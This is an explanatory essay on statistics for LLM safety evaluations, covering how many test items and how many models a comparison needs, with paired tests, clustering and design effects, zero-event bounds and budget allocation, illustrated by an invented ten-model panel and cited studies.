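# How many models and test items a safety comparison needs: sample size in small model panels

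## What a model panel is and what is asked of it

A model panel is the set of language models that one study tests side by side. In a safety evaluation, researchers give every model the same prompts or scenarios, called items, and grade each response as safe or unsafe. Many such studies test about ten models on a few hundred items. Researchers then conclude from the results that one model behaves more safely than another, or that the most capable models differ from smaller ones. Sample size here means both the number of models and the number of items, and testing many items does not always make up for testing few models.

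The data fit in a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and "safe" or "unsafe" in each cell. These labels often start as finer scores. For example, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) scored responses on a scale, counted scores of 4 or more as safe and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe, and treated the 0.7% that were invalid or missing as blanks. A model's unsafe rate is the share of "unsafe" cells in its row.

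Suppose a study tests ten models on the same 300 items, with one response per item. Five are frontier models (roughly, the most capable of their day) and five are smaller. A model's true unsafe rate is the rate it would show on an unlimited supply of similar items. Unsafe rates are around 20%, and within each group the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so most models fall between 10% and 30%. These numbers are assumptions for illustration, and I use the same ten models as the example from here on.

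### How far a rate moves by chance

A model with a true unsafe-response rate of 20% will seldom give exactly 60 unsafe responses to 300 items. It might give 54 on one set of items and 68 on another. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For a share p measured on n independent items, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8/300), or 2.3 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the formula for language models by treating the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible items, so that the score on 300 of them estimates the score on all.

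A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, a stated share of such ranges contains the true value. The usual 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a model with 60 unsafe responses in 300 has an interval from 15.5% to 24.5%. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value, and it can fall below the stated share. With only ten items, a model whose true rate is 20% gives no unsafe responses in about 11% of tests. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. In rare cases the interval lies entirely above the true rate, so overall the 95% intervals contain it about 89% of the time.

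Some quantities, such as a model's rank, have no simple formula for their standard error, so researchers estimate it with the bootstrap. A computer draws 300 items with replacement from the 300 in the study, so some items appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. It recomputes the result on this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The spread of the results approximates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items.

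Either method covers only the source of chance that the researcher sampled. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) had GPT-4 count how often a word appeared in random ten-word lists. It answered correctly in 89.0% of 500 trials, with a sampling margin of about 2.7 points. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, accuracy rose to 96.6%. They could not have found this difference by testing more lists with the original wording.

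### Five questions and their stable answers

An answer is stable if it would still hold with a new sample of test items, models or both. Which of these could have been different depends on the question.

| Question | What researchers compute | A stable answer survives a new draw of |
|---|---|---|
| Is model A safer than model B? | The difference between two unsafe rates | Items |
| How do the models rank? | The order of the ten unsafe rates | Items |
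| Do frontier models differ from smaller ones? | The group gap: mean unsafe rate of the smaller models minus that of the frontier models | Items; also models, if the claim reaches beyond these ten |
| Does safety track capability? | The correlation between capability scores and unsafe rates across models | Items; also models, if the claim reaches beyond these ten |
| Does a condition change behaviour on average? | Each model's unsafe rate with the condition minus its rate without it, averaged over the panel | Items; also models, if the claim reaches beyond these ten |

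When a study compares or ranks specific named models, the models are fixed and only the test items could have been different. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore treats models as fixed and questions as random. Its worked example compares six models of similar size on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The best and worst models were 5.3 points apart. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly at the 5% level, and three still did after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly 1,500 shared items were therefore too few to rank six similar models reliably.

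Some rankings change much more than others when the test items change. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four models by the research proposals they wrote, using 1,200 pairwise comparisons from 200 sets of background literature. The order stayed the same in all 10,000 redraws of those sets. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), which compares several ways of building a small model, one variant came first in 52% of redraws of the test tasks and another in 42%. Leaving out a single task changed those shares to 27% and 67%. Final scores alone don't show how stable a ranking is. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mean safety scores over ten domains differed among its twenty models (p = .04). This overall test is evidence that at least some of the models differ, but it doesn't show whether the model in fourth place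 is safer than the one in fifth.

Group comparisons are also hard to interpret because "frontier models" can mean five particular systems or a whole class. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that one Qwen model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, scored about 12 points lower on safety than a Qwen model that uses all of them. The authors say the pattern suggests that the number of active parameters matters more than the total. Running each model ten times makes the estimated gap between these two models more precise, but the suggestion is about models in general, and reruns don't add models to the sample. The authors advise reading their comparisons of size and family as descriptive findings, not rankings.

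A study of how safety relates to capability gets one data point from each model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compiled public evidence on ten models, including a capability score and a score for resistance to repeated attacks. The ten pairs of scores in its table have a correlation of 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.75, and half of the capability scores are estimates. The interval includes both a moderate negative relationship and a strong positive one, and Ulurmak and Kurban call the result indeterminate.

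Splitting each model's results into parts produces more data points but no more models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages, which gave 100 combinations. Across these, higher accuracy on a general-knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). Removing the average of each model and of each language weakened the correlation to −0.03, so the relationship came almost entirely from differences among the ten models and among the ten languages.

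The effect of a condition is easier to study with a small panel, because each model is compared with itself and its general level of safety cancels out. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared scenarios that offered an AI agent a safe way forward with scenarios that did not. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe path, and the interval for each model's increase excluded zero. If the condition had no effect and the models were independent, all 20 would show an increase in about one in a million studies. Models with shared ancestry are not independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for this agreement. The average size of an effect is a separate question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) averages such effects over 34 models and 200 questions but resamples only the questions,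 so its intervals leave out how much the average would change with 34 other models.

One study can need more than one kind of redraw. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, redrew the 14 test tasks to get intervals for the leaderboard, and redrew the 24 or 12 models to get an interval for a correlation.

### Three thousand responses, ten models

Testing ten models on 300 items gives 3,000 responses, but these are not independent observations. Some models give unsafe responses more often than others, so responses from the same model resemble one another more than they resemble responses from a different model. This dependence among observations that share a source is called clustering. A researcher who ignored it would report a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the mean unsafe rate.

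The intraclass correlation measures the strength of clustering as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated it for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 medical practices. The correlation is near 0 when a characteristic is unrelated to the patient's practice and near 1 when the practice largely determines it. The highest value, 0.288, was for whether a patient's kidney test was up to date, which was true of 79.4% of 8,808 patients. The standard error of that percentage was 3.1 points after allowing for clustering, but would have been about 0.4 if the patients had been treated as independent.

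In the invented panel, the variance between models is 0.1², or 0.01, and the total variance of a cell is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore about 0.06. Even a correlation this small can matter, because its effect grows with the size of the cluster. The design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations per cluster. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methods guide, gives an example with clusters of 20 people and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, which nearly doubles the sample a study needs. In the invented panel, with 300 responses per model, it is 19.7.

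The 3,000 responses are then equivalent to about 152 independent ones for estimating the mean unsafe rate of models in general, and the standard error is 3.2 percentage points instead of 0.7. This calculation ignores any gap between groups and the fact that all the models answer the same items. Testing each model on 3,000 items would raise the total to 30,000 responses, but these would be equivalent to only about 159 independent ones, and adding more items could never raise that number above 160.

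Items form clusters too. AURA-Eval built its 1,249 test cases from 152 source scenarios and resampled whole scenarios with all their variants. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. The rows of the table are not always independent either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* covers 61 model configurations from only five model families, and checks its results by refitting the analysis to 16 base models.

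Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, showed that a bootstrap that redraws single cells from a table like this one seriously understates the variance, because it breaks up the rows and columns that hold similar values. A cluster bootstrap redraws whole clusters, such as all the responses of one model. To let both models and items vary, Owen redraws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they cross. If a model is drawn twice and an item three times, their shared cell counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates with people and words. This method somewhat overstates the variance. Owen cites a proof by the statistician Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap gets the variance exactly right for such tables.

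Whether to redraw the models depends on how one reads the panel. On the fixed reading, a conclusion concerns only the models tested, so only the items are redrawn. *MisleadQA* (2026) kept the same six models through 10,000 redraws of its items. On the sampled reading, the tested models stand for a wider population, and others could have been tested instead. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) describe the same choice in economics in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*. In their simulation with 100 clusters, one method gave a standard error of 0.007 and another 0.051. The smaller figure is right if those 100 clusters are the whole population of interest, and the larger one is right if they are a few out of many. Nobody can tell which case applies from the data alone, so the researcher has to know how the clusters came into the study. Some papers state their reading. *The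 psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes that its intervals do not describe variability across a population of models, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that its bootstrap does not cover a different sample of models. Many papers do not state their reading, and statisticians dispute when a panel that nobody drew at random can count as a sample.

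## Sampling theory for items: comparing two named models

In a comparison of two named models, chance affects only which items the researchers use and how each model responds to them. Miller separates these two sources by writing a model's score on an item as s = x + ε, where x is the average score the model would get over unlimited attempts at that item and ε is the actual score's difference from that average. The variance of the scores is then Var(x) + E[σ²], where σ² is the variance of repeated responses to one item and E[σ²] is its average over all items. Dividing this sum by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error. With one safe-or-unsafe response per item, the sum equals p(1 − p), where p is the unsafe rate, so the 2.3-point standard error for a 20% unsafe rate already includes both sources of chance.

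Safety researchers usually write or collect their items instead of drawing them at random, so Miller's "super-population" is whatever those items resemble. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A standard error from such prompts describes how the result would vary over more prompts of the same kind, not over ordinary use. The prompts may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

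### Two models on the same items

In the invented panel, model A has an unsafe rate of 20% and model B has a rate of 12%. If each had answered its own set of 300 items, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two variances. The standard error would be √((0.16 + 0.106)/300), or 3.0 points, and the 95% interval would extend 5.8 points either side of the estimate. An observed difference of 8 points would therefore have an interval from 2.2 to 13.8 points.

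The two models answered the same items, though, and a prompt that gets an unsafe response from one model is more likely than average to get one from the other. A paired analysis uses this by subtracting the scores item by item. The variance of the difference is then Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), which shrinks as the correlation between the two models' scores rises. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the interval around the same 8-point difference narrows to between 3.8 and 12.2 points.

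With these rates and this correlation, both models respond unsafely to about 27 of the 300 items and safely to about 231. The whole 8-point difference comes from the other 42 items, of which 33 get an unsafe response only from A and 9 only from B.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but measurements on other kinds of tests support it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks at between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin for the invented pair would be 4.9 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 3.3 points at 0.7. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, that implies a correlation near 0.5. Wang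 used only tests with correct answers, such as coding and mathematics. Safety items could behave differently, for example if two developers trained their models to refuse different things.

Pairing can change which results count as evidence. Miller invents two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", and three tests. Dreadnought wins two of them, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins one by 2.5. Only Galleon's win has a paired interval that excludes zero, because that test has 5,000 questions, so the paired results favor Galleon even though Dreadnought has more wins.

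### The smallest difference a study can detect

Before running a study, a researcher needs to know how large a true difference must be for the study to be likely to detect it. In the paired comparison, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were exactly 4.2 points, half of all studies would fail to detect it. For 80% of studies to detect it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors, or about 6.0 points. A paired analysis would detect the 8-point difference between A and B in about 96% of studies, compared with 77% for an unpaired one.

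Miller turns this reasoning into a formula for the number of items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The researcher chooses δ, the difference to detect, and estimates the other quantities from earlier data. ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' average scores. σ²_A and σ²_B are each model's variance across repeated responses to the same item, averaged over items, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per item. With one response per item, the second bracket is the variance of the item-by-item differences, which is 0.136 for the invented pair.

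| Items | Unpaired 95% margin | Paired 95% margin | Minimum detectable difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10.1 | ±7.2 | 10.3 |
| 300 | ±5.8 | ±4.2 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | ±3.2 | ±2.3 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 | ±1.3 | 1.9 |

All values are in percentage points, for unsafe rates near 20% and 12% and a correlation of 0.5. Going from 300 items to 3,000 cuts the smallest detectable difference by about two-thirds. Adding items keeps making this comparison more precise, unlike an estimate of the average over models in general.

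Miller's examples give similar magnitudes but contain an error. The main one assumes that the models' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that repeated responses do not vary, and that the correlation between models is 0.5. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 969 items, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. In another example with 198 items, raising the number of responses per item from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Both calculations set ω² to 1/9, which fits a correlation of one-third, but the stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. With 1/12, the first example needs about 727 items, and the minimum detectable difference in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The advice to use at least 1,000 items is still reasonable for safety tests with one response per item, because single responses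 add variance that the first example leaves out. The invented pair would need about 1,180 items to detect a 3-point difference.

Researchers can also compute the minimum detectable difference after a study, from the spread they observed. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of automated code editing, does this and omits the more familiar "post hoc power", which gives no information beyond the p-value.

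The 6-point figure assumes that the researcher picked the pair before seeing any results. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally safe, two or three pairs would still appear to differ by chance at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by 45 guards against this but raises the minimum detectable difference for each pair to about 8.7 points. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied a similar correction to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. The developers had published only overall scores, so Chandrahas could not pair the answers, and a paired test might have separated more of the models. A safety study that releases its results for each item lets others run that test.

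### When unsafe responses are rare

Suppose a model gives no unsafe responses to 300 items. The usual formula fails here, as in the ten-item example, so a better approach is to find the highest true unsafe rate at which this result would not be too unlikely. A model with unsafe rate p gives no unsafe responses to 300 independent items with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of items approximates this bound well, giving 0.3% for 1,000 items and 0.1% for 3,000. Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57% for the 520 prompts of AdvBench.

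Two models can therefore both give no unsafe responses in a test even when their unsafe rates differ by a large factor. A model with an unsafe rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of giving no unsafe responses on 300 items, and a model with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. If their unsafe responses are independent, both models give none in about 16% of studies, so they tie even though one is five times as likely to respond unsafely. Such ties are more common if the same items tend to elicit unsafe responses from both models.

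It is also weak evidence of a difference if one model gives no unsafe responses and the other gives a few. For small counts, Chandrahas's software uses the exact form of McNemar's test, which looks only at items where the two models differ. If the models were equally safe, each such item would be equally likely to count against either one. Five unsafe responses from one model and none from the other give a p-value of 0.063, and six against none give 0.031. A model with no unsafe responses on 300 items is therefore distinguishable only from a model that failed at least six of them, or 2%. The other model needs a true unsafe rate of about 2.6% to fail at least six items in 80% of studies.

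The required number of prompts grows quickly when both models have low but nonzero unsafe-response rates. Kaur calculates that telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model when the results are unpaired. With 520 prompts, a study would detect the difference about 23% of the time. Pairing with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the requirement to roughly 2,500 shared items, about eight times the 300 in the invented panel. On those 300 items, the two models would give about 3 and 1.5 unsafe responses on average.

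Showing that one model's unsafe rate is below a limit takes far fewer items than comparing two models' rates. Kaur points out that with 299 prompts, a model with a 1% unsafe rate has less than a 5% chance of giving no unsafe responses. The strength of the evidence from a clean run depends on the rates being compared. By Kaur's formula, a clean run on 300 items multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate against a 1% rate by 4.5, but it multiplies the odds of 0.05% against 0.1% by only 1.2, which is almost no evidence. The invented panel could support a claim that each of two models responds unsafely less than about 1% of the time on items like these, but could rarely support a claim about which is safer.

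### Items that share a template or scenario

All the figures so far assume that the 300 items are independent. But safety researchers often produce items by filling in templates or rewording a smaller set of scenarios, and a model that handles one version safely tends to handle the others safely too. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, again gives the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance, where m is now the number of items per template and ρ is the intraclass correlation. If templates vary in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

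If the 300 items came from 30 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The items would provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the minimum detectable difference between A and B would rise from 6.0 to 8.2 points, slightly more than their true difference. With 12 templates of 25 versions each and the same ρ, the design effect would be 3.4 and the minimum detectable difference 11 points. Normal-approximation intervals may also be too narrow with so few templates, and simulations can measure by how much.

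For a comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation of the item-by-item differences. If a template raises both models' unsafe rates by the same amount, its effect cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), for example, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The 20 answers to a prompt resembled one another (ρ was 0.258), so for estimating an overall rate, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers. But using the same prompts for every model made comparisons between models more precise. Applying the design effect to those comparisons would have widened their confidence intervals when they should have been narrowed.

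Clustered standard errors don't require a separate estimate of ρ. Miller's version starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for pairs of items in the same cluster. This term sums the products of the two items' deviations from the overall mean. A cluster counts as one observation if its items always agree, but if they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. For two models, the same calculation uses the item-by-item differences between their scores.

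Miller applied the method to three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it was about three times the ordinary one. MGSM translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages. Its clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so its 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The number of items alone doesn't determine the correction, so a safety study needs to report how many templates it used and which items came from each. The design effect is an approximation, and resampling existing results can show how well it predicts the variation on held-out items.

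Templates also weaken the zero-events bound, because clustering always makes a clean result more likely for a given unsafe rate, as Kaur notes. Replacing 300 with 158 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a model in which the unsafe rate varies between templates. Kaur also counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is adapted to the last response. Another independent trial requires starting again with a different tester or a new random seed.

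### Several responses to each item

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response once and an unsafe one the next time. Averaging K responses per item divides the response variance by K but doesn't change the variation between items. In Miller's example, which assumes that item difficulty is spread evenly, two responses per item reduce the variance of a model's score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

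Repeated responses are another form of clustering, with each item as a cluster. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* applies the design effect to comparisons. If each of n items has m pairs of responses, the pairs are together worth nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs, where ρ is the share of the variance in the paired differences that lies between items. An item is therefore never worth more than 1/ρ independent pairs, however large m is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how low this limit can be. When AI graders rated the same answer ten times, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeating the ratings also does not correct a grader's consistent errors.

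For the invented pair on 300 items, the 95% margin depends on ρ as follows.

| Responses per item | Margin if ρ = 0.2 | Margin if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| 2 | ±3.2 | ±3.7 |
| 5 | ±2.5 | ±3.4 |
| 10 | ±2.2 | ±3.3 |
| Unlimited | ±1.9 | ±3.2 |

For the same number of model calls, adding new items reduces the margin more than repeating existing ones. One response to each of 1,500 items takes as many calls as five responses to each of 300, and would bring the margin down to 1.9 points for any value of ρ. Repetition makes sense when new items are hard to get, as with expert-written scenarios or long agent tasks, and when ρ is low.

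On tests with correct answers, ρ is often low. Wang found that once the answers are paired, randomness in the responses usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the responses, which corresponds to a ρ below 0.2. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging the responses as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

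The balance also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. On one coding test, Wang found that responses contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.8 and questions contributed more at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. It can also turn response variance, which averaging repeated responses would remove, into variance between items, which that averaging cannot reduce.

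Refusals seem to vary less from one response to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts and collected 20 responses to each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got inconsistent decisions, and the rest got the same decision every time. This suggests that much of the variation in a single model's score lies between items. It does not determine ρ for a comparison, because prompts that both models always refuse contribute nothing to their difference. A pilot study with a few responses per item could estimate ρ.

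Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because a single response matched the majority decision 92.4% of the time and three matched it 95% of the time. That recommendation suits a study that needs the right label for each prompt. One response per prompt is enough to estimate the overall unsafe rate without bias, because a prompt that draws unsafe responses 30% of the time has a 30% chance of being counted as unsafe.

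This also limits what one can conclude from *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026). With three responses to each of 90 prompts, two models had nearly equal safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%, and Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides such differences. But those failure rates count every unclear refusal as a full failure, while the scores give it half credit. On the scale of the original scores, the 100-response results are about 0.92 and 0.88. The expected average is the same for three responses per prompt as for 100, and the drop from 0.978 to 0.88 is far larger than chance would produce in 270 responses, so something besides the number of responses must have differed between the two tests. The study is better evidence on when to stop sampling,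 because the estimates hardly improved beyond about 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

Extra responses can also change what a study measures. If a prompt counts as failed when any of its responses is unsafe, the failure rate rises with every added response, and two models are comparable only if they answered each prompt the same number of times. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. The testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and judged the model's behaviour more harmful than a standard refusal on four prompts, or 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive single responses, and the report does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive one.

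## Sampling theory for models: comparing frontier with smaller models

Adding items makes a comparison of two named models more precise, but a comparison of frontier models with smaller ones can also depend on which models are chosen. Testing five other frontier models and five other smaller ones would give a different gap, even with unlimited items. If the conclusion is about frontier models in general, the standard error of the gap has to include this variation.

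### The variance of the group gap

Score an unsafe response as 1 and a safe one as 0. When model m from group g answers item i, the score is a sum of parts:

score = μ_g + a_m + b_i + c_gi + d_mi + e

Here μ_g is the mean unsafe rate of all models of that kind, and a_m is how far model m lies from that mean. Item i shifts the unsafe rate of every model by b_i, and that of models in group g by a further c_gi. The term d_mi is the effect specific to model m on item i, such as a wording that gets past one company's safety training, and e is the randomness of a single response. One response per item is not enough to separate d from e, so this calculation adds their variances together as σ²_within.

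The group gap is the average score of the smaller models minus the average score of the frontier models. The b terms cancel, because both groups answered the same items. The a terms average over G models in each group and add 2σ²_model/G to the variance. The d and e terms average over G × n responses in each group and add 2σ²_within/(Gn). The c terms do not cancel, and testing more models does not reduce them, because all models in a group share them. They add σ²_gap/n, where σ²_gap is the variance of the group gap from one item to another. In total:

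Var(group gap) = 2σ²_model/G + 2σ²_within/(Gn) + σ²_gap/n

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent expression for psychology experiments. In its example, all participants judge the same set of targets, some under mental load and others without it. Here, models correspond to participants, test items to targets, and the frontier or smaller label to the presence or absence of mental load.

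Data from real models show the effect of cancelling b. Mandujano Reyes tested whether the six models in the MMLU-Pro comparison differed at all, using the F statistic, which compares the variation between models with the leftover variation. F was 2.90 when the analysis ignored which question each answer belonged to. Removing the differences in difficulty between questions raised it to 4.45 on the same answers.

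The last term is usually small when there are hundreds of items. If the gap varied from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this term would raise the standard error in the invented panel only from 6.5 to 6.6 points. Leaving it out gives a simpler formula:

Var(group gap) ≈ 2(σ²_model + σ²_within/n)/G

The number of items, n, divides only σ²_within. The number of models divides everything.

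### What more items and more models achieve

In the invented panel, σ²_model is 0.01 of a total variance of 0.16, which leaves 0.15 for variation within a model. Part of that 0.15 is item difficulty, which cancels, so using all of it as σ²_within slightly overstates the uncertainty.

A researcher who pools the responses compares 1,500 from the smaller models with 1,500 from the frontier models. The standard error is √(2 × 0.16/1,500), or 1.5 points, and the 95% margin is ±2.9 points. If the researcher instead treats the models as the sampled units, the standard error is √(2 × (0.01 + 0.15/300)/5), or 6.5 points, and the margin is about ±15 points. This margin is 2.31 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96 because the researcher has to estimate the spread between models from only ten of them. Simulations can check how well such intervals hold with so few models.

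Suppose the smaller models' average unsafe rate is 10 percentage points higher than the frontier models'. The pooled interval runs from about 7 to 13 points, which would lead a reader to conclude that frontier models are safer. The other interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so a reader could not tell which group is safer.

| Design | 95% margin if models vary by 10 points | 95% margin if models vary by 5 points |
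|---|---|---|
| 5 models per group, 300 items | ±14.9 | ±8.0 |
| 5 models per group, 3,000 items | ±14.6 | ±7.4 |
| 10 models per group, 300 items | ±9.6 | ±5.2 |
| 20 models per group, 300 items | ±6.6 | ±3.5 |

"Vary by" means the standard deviation of true unsafe rates within a group. In the first column, using ten times as many items narrows the margin by 0.3 points, and an unlimited number would narrow it hardly any further. Doubling the number of models narrows it by more than 5 points. If the models vary by only 5 points, adding items helps slightly more, but doubling the models still narrows the margin far more than using ten times as many items.

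Judd and colleagues illustrate the same imbalance with a design that has 300 units of one kind and 10 of the other, as the invented panel does. If the two kinds contribute similar amounts of variance, adding ten units to the smaller sample will generally help more than adding ten to the larger one. In the invented panel, ten extra items would change the margin by about a hundredth of a point.

### How many models a study needs

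With five models per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 21 points. That gap is as large as the unsafe rate, so the study would be reliable only if the frontier models were almost perfectly safe or the smaller ones were about twice as unsafe. If models vary by 5 points, the smallest gap the study can detect with the same probability falls to about 11 points.

| True gap | Models per group if models vary by 10 points | Models per group if models vary by 5 points |
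|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67 | 20 |
| 10 points | 18 | 6 |
| 20 points | 6 | 3 |

With 300 items, detecting a 5-point gap at 80% power could take about 67 frontier models, and that many distinct ones probably do not exist at any one time.

Adding test items cannot make up for having too few models. If the true gap were 10 points, a study with five models per group would detect it slightly more than a quarter of the time with 300 items and about 29% of the time with an unlimited number. In many designs with two sampled factors, the smaller sample limits power, however large the other becomes. Judd and colleagues find that this surprises researchers, who tend to assume that enough participants will eventually give any experiment adequate power. Studies that do reach significance would typically overstate the 10-point gap by about half, because an estimate usually has to be near 15 points to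 count as significant here.

These calculations depend on how much models vary, which few studies have measured so far. In *AMEL* (2026), which examines how earlier messages affect the judgments of 12 models from five providers, differences between models made up 2.6% of the variance in a bias score. For a 20% unsafe rate, the same share would mean a standard deviation between models of about 6.4 percentage points, which is between the two values in the tables. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share, 66.7%, for seven models on multilingual understanding tasks. But that analysis used averages over whole benchmarks, and averaging removes most of the randomness in single answers, so the figure can't be used in the formula for single responses.

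Their results for reasoning tasks do bear on σ²_gap. On those tasks, 46.3% of the variance came from particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks, more than came from differences in the models' overall performance. If safety tests behave similarly, the gap between frontier and smaller models could depend heavily on which hazards the items cover, and adding more items about the same hazard would not reduce that dependence.

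A ten-model study is also too small to measure the variation between models precisely. If the true rates are roughly normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 10 points within groups is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 7 to 19. Researchers planning a study would do better to take the standard deviation from earlier, larger panels with similar items, and to check whether the plan would still work if it were twice as high.

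### Dividing a budget between models and items

A researcher can calculate which mix of models and items gives the smallest standard error for a given budget. Each model adds a fixed cost, C_model, for getting access, setting it up and checking that the grader handles its responses. Running and grading one item on one model costs C_item. A study with G models in each of the two groups and n items per model therefore costs 2G(C_model + nC_item).

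For a fixed budget, more items per model means fewer models, so the variance is proportional to

(σ²_model + σ²_within/n) × (C_model + nC_item)

When multiplied out, only two terms depend on n. One is nσ²_modelC_item, which grows as n grows, and the other is σ²_withinC_model/n, which shrinks. Their product is the same for every n, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best number of items per model:

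n* = √[(C_model/C_item) × (σ²_within/σ²_model)]

The optimal number of items, n*, does not depend on the budget, so a study with a larger budget should add models and keep the number of items the same. If adding a model costs as much as 100 items, n* is √(100 × 15), or about 40 items. If models vary by only 5 points, n* is about 80.

At that cost ratio, the hypothetical panel of ten models with 300 items each costs as much as 4,000 single items. The same money would pay for 28 models with 40 items each. This would reduce the margin for the group gap from ±14.9 points to ±9.1, and the minimum detectable difference from about 21 points to about 13. The exact number of items is not critical, since 20 models with 100 items each cost the same as the original panel and give a margin of ±10.1 points.

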